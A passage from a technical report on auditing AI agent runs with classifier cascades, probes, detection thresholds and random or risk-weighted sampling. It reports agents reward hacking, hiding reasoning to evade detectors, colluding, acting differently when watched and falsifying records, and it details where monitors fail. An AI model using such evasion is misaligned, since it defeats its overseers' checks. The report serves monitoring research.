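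Training a probe poses a similar difficulty because people usually label an exchange as a whole, though the harm in it may begin halfway through. A probe trained to give every token the exchange's label learns to flag harmless openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not raise an alarm. Attacks got past the probe least often with both changes in place.

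### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic put these pieces together to protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks the user's request and the model's reply together while the model is still writing. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the reply, so refusals take the place of flags.

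Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four classifier systems. The last-generation system uses one classifier for requests and another for replies. The exchange classifier judges each reply together with its request. The two-stage cascade is the system whose figures appear above, and the production system replaces the cascade's first stage with a linear probe.

| System | Compute, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
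| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

In the production system, the probe uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also examines the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. During a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

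The production system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, because an updated second-stage model had already cut compute threefold. The remaining factor of about 14 is reasonably close to the 18 that the compute formula gives for an escalation rate of 5.5% and a first stage that uses no compute.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system to test its resistance, in about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight, but they did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

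One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The test is good evidence that the eightfold cut in compute from that cascade did not badly weaken the defence, but much poorer evidence that the production system is stronger. A system that withstands paid testers may also still fail against other attackers. Experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and considerable effort, found methods that defeated the two-stage cascade on all the questions.

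The red-teaming nevertheless fills a gap in the 2025 study, because the attackers in the 2026 tests worked against the system itself. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already cut computation more than tenfold by putting a probe in front of a large classifier, without significantly reducing performance. But they looked only at users' prompts, and the attackers who wrote their hardest test prompts had been trying to beat different classifiers.

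If the invented service had the same rates per run, it would audit 55,000 runs a month for about $2,600 and raise 500 flags, which reviewers could handle in 83 hours. An auditor that looks for every kind of misconduct will probably raise far more flags than one that looks only for weapons questions.

### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the rest to a language model, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash in the best version. When harm is rare, the upper threshold saves almost no language-model calls because so few prompts reach it. An operator who wants a written rationale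 for every flag may prefer to send the highest-scoring prompts to the language model as well.

The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It also had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Sending 8% should cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything, according to the cost formula, so the two results probably come from different threshold settings. The error bars are wide, and many of the differences between settings could be noise.

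Kramár and colleagues calculated these errors by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting suits a service with rare attacks much better than the equal weights in the Purdue auditor's score do.

Their most useful finding for anyone building a trigger is about prompt length. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with computer code. The table gives the error rates of four monitors, each used alone.

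| Monitor | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

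An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It does almost as well as Flash on short attacks but misses seven in eight very long ones, and a probe that takes a plain average misses nearly all of those. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further work, averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so the surrounding code cannot dilute the signal. Training directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute.

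These monitors gave final verdicts. A trigger would use a lower threshold and would miss fewer attacks. Still, an operator who had tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have expected an r₁ of about 90% and got about 12% on long ones. When conversations turned malicious over several turns, even the rolling-window probe missed about twice as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

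### Stopping early within the probe

The first stage can also use more computation on hard cases. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear probe's weighted sum with terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs, then in threes, and so on up to fives. The classifier computes the linear part first and stops if the resulting probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds the pairs, checks again, and continues while the result is uncertain. Each set of terms is trained with the earlier ones frozen, so every stopping point gives a usable classifier.

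On WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, stopping the classifier early often matched running it in full, and took only slightly more computation than a linear probe. But the full classifier was not much better than the probe. On Gemma 3 27B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 88.0 with the probe to 88.9 with the full classifier, and the gain was below 1.4 points on all four models tested. In selective auditing, the first stage already takes so little computation that reducing it further hardly matters. The classifier's extra terms would be worth adding if they sent fewer harmless runs to the auditor or missed fewer harmful ones.

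### A classifier that reads the transcript

An operator without access to activations can train a small separate model on the text. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) did this to detect reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's automatic check without doing what the task intended. They trained a network with about 14 million parameters on a laptop in 15 hours. The network turns a transcript into 128 numbers, and a linear classifier turns those into a score.

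On 690 test runs, the small network caught 83.0% of the hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. A large language model acting as a judge caught 71.3% at the same rate. By a rough estimate, scoring a run with the small network costs about a millionth of a dollar in electricity, while the judge costs about a cent.

At these rates, the classifier would escalate 166 of the invented service's 200 harmful runs and about 50,000 harmless ones. The scoring would cost about $1 and the audits about $2,400. If the auditor caught 80% of the harmful runs it received, the service would find 133. The five broad rules in the previous section found 112 and cost about $14,000.

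Those figures use the recall from one benchmark and one kind of misconduct, and recall may well be lower in practice. Belenky and colleagues found that the network depended heavily on the agent's account of its reasoning. When they removed that text, recall fell from 83.0% to 8.5%. A version trained without the reasoning reached only 22.8%, because many hacks consisted of ordinary-looking commands for listing and reading files. An agent that hides its reasoning, or writes a misleading version, could easily evade such a trigger.

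The hacks in the test were also artificial, because the agents had been instructed to hack. Another model had rewritten the transcripts to hide the instructions, but Belenky and colleagues still had to discard 1,246 of the 3,632 because the agents' text mentioned them. Agents that hack without being told to may write quite differently.

Activations may help a classifier decide when to trigger an audit. *hacktrace* (2026) detects shortcuts by coding agents from the model's activations as it writes, using about as much compute as generating one extra token. Its most accurate detector used both the activations and the finished code. When the researchers trained a model with a penalty for triggering a detector based on wording, the model learned to evade that detector, but the activation-based one still worked. They also found that labels should record whether an agent attempted a shortcut, not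 whether the shortcut succeeded.

### Choosing the threshold

The easiest way to set a threshold is to start from the budget. An operator who can run 50,000 audits a month scores last month's runs, sorts them, and puts the threshold at the 50,000th highest score. This method needs no labels, but it doesn't measure recall.

Many researchers instead choose the threshold based on the false alarm rate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its probe's threshold so that 5% of the harmless validation examples exceed it. For the two-stage cascade in the table above, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues limited false alarms only at the second stage, which they set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. This makes sense because the auditor can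 correct the first stage's false alarms but never receives the attacks it misses.

Setting the first stage by recall requires labelled harmful examples that played no part in training. Suppose that an operator wants r₁ to be at least 95%, fixes a threshold, and finds that all n harmful examples score above it. If the true recall were below 95%, the probability of this result would be less than 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59,

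0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

which is under 5%. So if all of 59 independent harmful examples pass a threshold fixed beforehand, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. With 58 examples the probability is 5.1%, just too high. If one example fails, the same claim needs 93 examples, and if two fail it needs 124. A claim of 99% recall needs 299 examples with no failures.

"Fixed beforehand" matters because repeated attempts make a lucky pass likely. If an operator tries ten unrelated classifiers, each with a true recall just below 95%, the chance that at least one passes all 59 examples is about 39%. However, the operator can safely try several thresholds on one classifier by starting with the lowest, raising it step by step, and stopping before the first one that misses an example. The operator can end up with a threshold that is too high only if the first such threshold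 passes all 59 examples, and the chance of that is still below 5%.

### Guarantees when the labels come from the auditor

Database researchers have studied a closely related problem. They want to find all the records of some kind in a large collection, using a cheap score for every record and a limited number of expensive labels. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, worked with biologists who had nine months of video of flowers and wanted the frames that showed hummingbirds, fewer than one in a thousand. The biologists asked for at least 90% recall. The guarantee takes the form

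Pr(recall ≥ γ) ≥ 1 − δ

where γ is the target and δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept. Simply choosing the cutoff that reaches the target on a validation set does not provide this, as *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) explains. An earlier system that Kang and colleagues tested reached its recall target only about half the time.

SUPG labels a random sample and leaves a safety margin for sampling error. It makes a record's chance of being sampled proportional to the square root of its score, because sampling all records equally would waste most of the labels on negatives. It also includes some records chosen without regard to score, in case the scores are misleading.

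The safety margin in SUPG relies on an approximation that is exact only for very large samples. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) found cases where SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time when the user had allowed 10%. The paper's replacement for SUPG, BARGAIN, has a guarantee that holds for samples of any size.

But Zeighami and colleagues also proved that when a collection contains few positives, no method can both guarantee recall and remain useful. Missing even one or two positives then puts recall below the target, and a modest sample can't rule out that some positives have low scores. The only safe choice is to set the threshold so low that nearly everything passes. They therefore offer users a weaker guarantee that should hold on realistic data but not in the worst case.

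*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to cascades with two thresholds. A small model first reads extracts from a document. If it is unsure, it reads the whole document, and if it is still unsure, it passes the document to an expensive model. The two thresholds affect each other, so the method considers up to 2,048 pairs and chooses the cheapest that passes a statistical test. For each first threshold, it tests the second thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stops at the first failure, following the step-by-step procedure described above. It therefore divides its allowed failure probability among at most 32 sequences rather than 2,048 pairs.

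CascadeFilter guarantees agreement with the expensive model, but this guarantee is of little use when harm is rare. At the invented service, a classifier that called every run harmless would agree with the auditor on 98.98% of runs. It would meet the 90% target in He and colleagues' main experiments without catching any harmful runs. The method does not extend directly to recall, because recall is the share of all harmful runs that the classifier catches, and nobody knows how many there are without labelling every run.

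The tests also give reason for caution. He and colleagues drew 20 samples in each of 13 settings and allowed each draw a 5% chance of failure. In one setting, where positives were rare, the method missed its target in six of the 20 draws. At a 5% failure rate, at least six misses would occur about once in 3,000 times. They say they still need to check these counts against their logs, and they do not claim that the experiments confirm the guarantee.

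### Too few harmful examples, or the wrong ones

All these guarantees are measured against the expensive model's judgments, which may be wrong. If a trigger escalates 95% of the runs that the invented service's auditor would flag, and the auditor recognises 80% of harmful runs, the operator can expect to catch only 76% of harmful runs.

Getting enough examples is also hard. With 20 harmful examples that all pass, an operator can claim only 86% recall at 95% confidence, or 74% with ten. To collect 59 by auditing random runs, the invented service would need about 369,000 audits, because only one run in 5,000 is harmful and the auditor misses a fifth of the harmful runs. The audits would cost about $17,600, and reviewers would have to separate the 59 from about 3,700 false alarms.

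Operators will therefore be tempted to use examples from red-teaming, past incidents or synthetic data. These are often near copies of one another. If 59 attacks are all variations on six basic methods, they may provide little more evidence than six independent examples, which support a claim of only 61% recall. Past incidents are also biased differently, because operators mostly know about the ones their existing triggers found.

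Adding more examples of the same kind does not solve this. A thousand short attacks would have given a precise but misleading estimate for the Gemini attention probe, which failed on long attacks. An operator should group its harmful examples by length, type of harm and source, and calculate r₁ separately for each group. The 59-example rule then applies to each group for which the operator wants to claim 95% recall. If a group has too few examples, the operator can lower the threshold for runs of that kind, or audit all such runs if there are few of them.

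## Drawing a random sample

A trigger finds only the kinds of harm that its rules describe or its training examples resemble. A random sample doesn't have this limitation, because every run has the same chance of selection whatever it contains. Random sampling is a poor way to catch particular harmful runs, but a much better way to measure how much harm there is.

### What a 1% sample catches

If the operator audits a random share s of all runs, the sample contains, on average, the same share of the harmful ones. The auditor flags a share r of those, so

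recall = s · r

which cannot exceed s. At the invented service, a 1% sample means 10,000 audits and costs $478. On average it contains two of the 200 harmful runs, and an auditor with 80% recall flags 1.6 of them. To catch half of the harmful runs this way, the service would have to audit 62.5% of its traffic. A random sample of 50,000 runs would find eight harmful ones, whereas the small text classifier in the previous section found 133 with about as many audits.

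The precision of the estimated base rate depends on how many runs the operator audits, and hardly at all on what share of the traffic they make up. If the service grew to ten million runs a month with the same base rate, 10,000 audits would catch a tenth as large a share of the harm but give an equally precise estimate.

That estimate is precise for common misconduct. If 1.9% of runs contained severe monitor evasion, as in the real coding sessions described earlier, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 190 cases, and the 95% margin of error would be about 0.27 percentage points. For harm as rare as one run in 5,000, the estimate is crude. Each harmful run in a 1% sample represents 100 in the whole traffic, so the estimate can only be a multiple of 100, and in about one month in seven it is 0. A low count is still evidence against a much higher rate. If there were 1,000 harmful runs a month,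 a 1% sample would contain two or fewer of them in less than one month in 300.

People have to check the sample's flags before counting them, because most are false alarms. Counting the raw flags would give an estimate of about 10,000 harmful runs a month instead of 200. Checking the sample's flags, about 102 in all, takes about 17 hours, which is feasible even where checking the flags from all traffic would not be.

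### How many audits it takes to see one case

If a share p of runs is harmful, a randomly chosen run is harmless with probability 1 − p. All n runs in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the 1% sample, p is 0.0002 and n is 10,000, which gives 87%. Solving for n gives the number of audits needed for a chosen probability c:

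n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small and c is 95%, this is very close to 3/p. For the invented service, that is about 15,000 audits, which would cost $717.

These are the chances that the auditor reads a harmful run. It may not recognise the run as harmful, so the chance of a correct flag is calculated with r·p in place of p. The 1% sample then has an 80% chance of producing at least one correct flag, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 18,700 audits.

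When failures are common, a fairly small number of audits is enough to find one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI researchers on whether they understand the work that AI systems produce for them. The paper calculates how many audits are needed to find at least one failure, assuming random selection and independent failures. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the invented service.

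| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.02% | 3,466 | 11,512 | 23,024 |

Bodkin and colleagues need only seventeen audits a quarter because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding, and a single failure is enough to prompt closer scrutiny. They advise auditors to rely on signs of risk as well when failure rates are lower. An operator looking for rare attacks faces a low rate from the start, so the same advice applies.

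Their scheme also has a rule worth copying, which lets auditors drop a planned audit if their preparation suggests it isn't needed, but requires them to carry out any audit selected by a required random draw. Otherwise the sample would gradually lose the cases that auditors find tedious or expect to be harmless, and nobody could tell which cases the remaining audits represent.

### Actions, runs, users and days

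The formula holds for randomly chosen runs even if a few users are responsible for all the harm. It fails when the operator draws runs in batches. Suppose that four users are responsible for 50 harmful runs each. A 1% sample of individual runs still has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the operator instead picks 1% of users and audits everything they did, the chance of including any of the four is

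1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

The sample still contains two harmful runs on average, but it usually contains none and occasionally contains 50. The operator has audited about 10,000 runs, but the number of independent draws is the number of users.

Sampling by day carries the same risk. An operator that audited every run on one randomly chosen day a month would have about a 3% chance of seeing an attack that lasted a single day. Sampling individual runs throughout the month is much more likely to catch part of such an attack. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so a random sample of 12 transcripts from all 1,200 would have had less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing all 700. An auditor would still have had to recognise the attack in records that some of the agents had falsified.

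A user can spread a harmful project over many runs that each look innocent, and only an auditor that reads them together can see it. An operator worried about this can draw a separate sample of users. Repeated misconduct also gives an auditor more chances to find it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one year and 68.6% over three, because the fault is still there the next year. A finished run usually has only one chance of being drawn, but if someone misuses the service in 50 runs, a 1% sample has a 39% chance of including at least one of them.

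Sampling single actions takes little effort but gives the auditor little context. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors miss more attacks when they have only the current message. If the operator samples actions and then audits the whole run around each one, long runs will be overrepresented. A 1% sample of actions will include at least one action from 63% of runs with 100 actions, but from only 5% of runs with five.

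The unit also determines what the estimate means. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of views at the image-sharing company Pinterest that went to forbidden content. It counts views rather than posts because one post may have millions of views and another none. To estimate the share of users who saw any forbidden content, the paper suggests sampling users first and then views within each user. An AI company could likewise report the share of runs that were harmful or the share of users who had a harmful run. In the example of the four users, the share of runs would be one in 5,000 and the share of users could be far lower.

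### Sampling some groups more heavily

An operator often knows which runs are more likely to be harmful. It can then use stratified sampling, which means dividing the runs into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose 50,000 of the invented service's runs have elevated permissions, such as the right to change production systems, and 150 of the 200 harmful runs are among them. The harm rate is 0.3% in that group and about 0.005% in the other 950,000 runs.

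With 10,000 audits, the operator could read 5,000 runs from each group, or 10% of the runs with elevated permissions and 0.53% of the rest. On average, the sample would contain 15 harmful runs from the first group and 0.26 from the second. A simple random sample of the same size would contain two on average.

Taken at face value, 15.26 harmful runs in 10,000 audits would suggest about 1,500 in a million, more than seven times the truth. To correct for the uneven sampling, the operator divides each finding by its chance of selection. A harmful run with elevated permissions counts as 1/0.10, or 10, and any other counts as 1/0.00526, or 190:

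15 × 10 + 0.26 × 190 ≈ 200

This inverse-probability weighting gives the right answer on average. For example, a run with a 10% chance of selection appears in one sample in ten and counts as ten when it does, so its average contribution is one.

The correction can be large. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that people add to AI agents. Skills with scripts made up only 11.5% of all skills, but the researchers made them 40% of the sample to have enough to study. The raw share of skills with flaws was 38.7%, and weighting lowered it to 27.3%. An automated scan of the full collection gave 26.1%.

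Weighting removes the bias, but not the uncertainty. In about three months out of four, the invented service's sample would contain no harmful runs from the large group, and the estimate would be around 150. In about one month in five it would contain one, and the estimate would jump to around 340. The variance of the estimated total is

Σ N_j² · (1 − n_j/N_j) · S_j² / n_j

where N_j is the number of runs in group j, n_j is the number audited, and S_j² is the variance within the group, here approximately p_j(1 − p_j). The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error.

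The formula also implies that the estimate is most precise when n_j is proportional to N_j·S_j, so larger and more varied groups get more audits. This is called Neyman allocation. The table compares three ways to use the 10,000 audits, assuming the auditor makes no mistakes.

| Allocation | Audits with elevated permissions | Other audits | Harmful runs in the sample | Standard error of the total |
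| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to group size | 500 | 9,500 | 2.0 | 141 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15.3 | 104 |
| Neyman | 2,841 | 7,159 | 8.9 | 95 |

Proportional allocation does no better than a simple random sample. Neyman allocation gives the smallest error, but it finds far fewer harmful runs than an equal split because it puts more audits into the large group, where 50 scattered harmful runs cause most of the uncertainty. An operator that wants cases to act on would put even more audits into the risky group, but a reliable estimate of the total also requires enough audits of the large group.

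Equal allocation can also do badly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often language models answered exam questions correctly, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Equal allocation wasted checks on confidence groups that were tiny. At the invented service, however, the small group should get extra audits because its harm rate is 57 times higher.

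Choi and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was often a very poor estimate of the probability that they were correct, but the audit estimates showed almost no bias. To improve precision, the grouping only has to separate better answers from worse ones. If it fails, the operator loses precision, but the estimate is still right on average. Stratification is therefore fairly safe to try with a doubtful indicator of risk. Neyman allocation is harder to apply because it requires the harm rate in each group, which the operator is trying to find out. The operator can get a rough estimate of these rates from a small pilot sample.

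### Sampling in proportion to risk

An operator with a risk score for every run need not divide runs into groups at all. It can make each run's chance of selection depend on its score. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is the risk score from an existing classifier, and ν, γ and ε are settings. For AI runs that all count equally, C can be 1. The chance that a single draw selects an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and the estimate divides each finding by that chance. The score affects only which items enter the sample. A language model then labels them without regard to the score.

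Software can draw a weighted random sample in one pass through the log, without holding the whole log in memory. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, as many as the budget allows. Items with higher weights are more likely to have small results and so to be selected.

In a year of daily use, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were.

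The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At 4, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as at 1. With such a steep preference, low-scoring items almost never enter the sample, and when a harmful one does, its enormous weight throws the estimate off. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations. They also watch the effective sample size,

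(Σa)² / Σa²

where a is the weight that each sampled item carries in the estimate. It equals the number of items when all the weights are the same and shrinks as a few items come to dominate. In the simulation it fell to 8% of the actual sample size at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4.

The constant ε is a floor that keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Without it, a run with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and no weighting could correct for its absence. The floor matters most when the classifier consistently misses a certain kind of case. An operator using the Gemini attention probe, which missed most attacks in very long prompts, would need a floor high enough to select a useful number of low-scoring long runs.

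A score that gets worse over time makes the estimates less precise but adds little bias. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the simulated classifier, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate degradation and 63% under severe degradation. An operator may therefore notice a failing classifier through wider intervals and fewer findings.

### Ranking unusual actions with Hodoscope

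A reviewer who only wants to find an example of misconduct can do much better than reviewing actions in random order. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that looks for actions that are common in one group of runs and uncommon in others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. A language model summarises each action in general terms, and the software places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map. It then ranks the actions for a person to review, favouring areas where the chosen group's actions are unusually dense and spreading its choices across the map.

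They tested the ranking on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and compared GPT-5's actions there with its actions on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Changing the test files, the kind of cheating they were looking for, made up 1.1% of the actions. The first example came at rank 4 on average in Hodoscope's ordering and at rank 91 in random order. Probability theory predicts the random-order result, because if a fraction p of the actions are cheating, the first one comes on average at about position 1/p, and 1/0.011 is about 91.

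| What determined the order | Average rank of the first cheating action |
| --- | --- |
| Full Hodoscope ranking | 4 |
| Density within the group, without comparing groups | 62 |
| Spread across the map only | 149 |
| Random order | 91 |

Merely spreading the choices across the map did worse than choosing at random. Comparing groups produced most of the gain on ImpossibleBench, although the rank without that comparison varied widely from trial to trial. On two other collections, the full ranking put the first case at ranks 1 and 3, compared with 6 and 29 in random order.

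Hodoscope can also uncover misconduct that nobody has thought to look for. Zhong and colleagues used it to discover that agents on another coding benchmark, Commit0, were copying answers from old versions of the code that the benchmark's designers had left in place. After the maintainers removed them, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. An automated auditor can easily miss such behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent retrieving a solution from a project's history, the model labelled it a routine step until they also gave it a report describing the problem. A random sample may well contain a new kind of harm that the auditor passes as harmless, so people should read part of any random sample themselves.

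The invented service could not count on similar gains. Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, and its advantage shrinks if the misconduct is equally common in every group. Zhong and colleagues warn that misconduct in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and 200 unrelated harmful runs in a million might form none. The ranking also doesn't give each run a known chance of selection, so the operator can't weight the findings to estimate how common the misconduct is and would still need a random sample.

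### Why draws should be unpredictable

If an operator audits every hundredth run, or everything that starts in the first minute of each hour, users who are trying to avoid detection may learn the pattern. Auditing this way could save effort, and it would work as well as a random draw if harm had nothing to do with timing.

Inspection games are mathematical models of this kind of contest. Game theorists began developing them in the 1960s to study arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting and environmental protection. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example in which a train passenger either pays the fare f or travels without a ticket and pays a fine b if an inspector checks. Each check costs the transport company e, which is less than the fine.

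No fixed choice is stable. If the company checks everyone, everyone pays and the checks are a waste of money. If it then stops checking, nobody pays, and checking becomes profitable again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, has both sides acting at random. The company checks with a probability p that makes paying and dodging cost the passenger the same:

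p · b = f, so p = f/b

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the company would check one passenger in 20. Passengers would dodge the fare at a rate of e/b, so the fines would exactly cover the cost of the checks.

Avenhaus mentions that Munich's inspection rate was close to the model's recommendation, but the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. He suggests this was partly because the checks weren't fully random. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them.

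The inspector can do even better by committing to a rate in advance. In the basic model in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), heavier punishment does not reduce crime in equilibrium. It only lets inspectors check less often. An inspector who credibly commits to a fixed rate of checking avoids this problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with m inspections to use over n periods, facing someone who can see each inspection as it happens. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, for example by using a roulette wheel that others can verify, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

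If an operator with a monthly audit budget uses it up by the 20th, a user who can tell is able to misuse the system for the rest of the month without risking an audit. Drawing a fresh random number for each run avoids this, since no run is certain to escape an audit. The number of audits will vary a little from month to month, but for a 1% sample of a million runs it will nearly always be within 200 of 10,000.

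An unpredictable audit can still be a weak deterrent. At a 1% sampling rate and 80% recall, a harmful run has a 0.8% chance of leading to a flag. A user who weighs the risk against the gain, as the passenger does, would be deterred only if the penalty were more than 125 times the gain from one run. Losing an account may be that serious for an established business, but is unlikely to be for someone who can open another in minutes. Avenhaus notes that inspection effort should be greatest where people gain most from breaking the rules, which is another reason to sample runs with elevated permissions more heavily.

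### Whether an AI system can be deterred

The theory assumes that the inspected party wants something, knows the risk of inspection and acts accordingly. Human users often fit that description, but an AI agent may not, and an audit can't punish it the way a fine punishes a passenger.

Training offers one route to a similar effect. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a language model that gives answers and a second one that decides which answers to audit. They say that a model has an "incentive" to do something only in the sense that training makes the behaviour more likely. Training pushes the first model towards good behaviour when

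p_audit · (r_A − r_M) − Ω > 0

where r_A is the reward for an answer that passes, r_M is the lower reward for one that an audit finds bad, and Ω is what the model gains in training from misbehaving. If only 1% of answers receive an audit, the difference between the rewards has to exceed 100 times Ω. An inaccurate auditor raises that requirement.

In one proposed training procedure, a judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the answering model nor the auditing model can see it. Even if the auditing model never raised a flag, the judge would therefore catch some of its misses. These reviews affect the models through training. Audits of a model already in use change its behaviour only if the developer uses the results to retrain it or the model learns about the audits from its instructions.

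Telling models about monitoring has had small and inconsistent effects. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gave models questions containing hints and recorded how often they acknowledged the hints in their reasoning. The models acknowledged them in 20.7% of trials normally and in 21.8% when told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that such warnings generally reduced collusion between agents only slightly. One agent colluded significantly more when told its thoughts would be monitored, and its written reasoning looked no more suspicious. However, *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that language-model agents behave differently when the context suggests that someone is observing them.

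None of these experiments closely matches random auditing with real consequences. The first two warn a model that someone is watching, but they don't give it anything to lose. An operator should not assume either that a 1% sample will deter an agent or that agents ignore monitoring.

If an agent behaved well only in the runs it expected the operator to audit, a predictable sample would show less misbehaviour than the rest of the traffic and give a misleading estimate. The safest time to draw the sample is after the run ends, using random numbers the agent cannot read or influence. Audits before an action are harder to hide, because the agent may notice the delay.

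Risk-weighted sampling gives an agent another way to avoid audits if the risk score depends on what the agent writes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied models that report which factors influenced their answers. When the chance of an audit rose in proportion to what a model reported, a simulated rational agent learned to leave factors out. Guaranteeing a minimum chance of audit, regardless of the report, restored truthful reporting. Five real language models also left out more under the proportional rule, although the researchers treat that result as showing only the direction of the effect. This is a second reason for operators to give every run a minimum chance of selection, and to keep that minimum independent of the agent's account of its own work.

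## Dividing a fixed budget

Selective auditing takes auditor tokens to audit triggered and random runs, and human hours to review the flags from both. The human hours usually run out first, so an operator should work out how many flags people can review before deciding how many runs to audit.

### Tokens and hours at the Purdue rates

The table applies the test results from Zhang and colleagues' Purdue study of the two-stage auditor to the hypothetical service's million runs a month. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each false alarm.

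| | Full monitoring | Tuned gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful runs flagged, of 200 | 163 | 146 |
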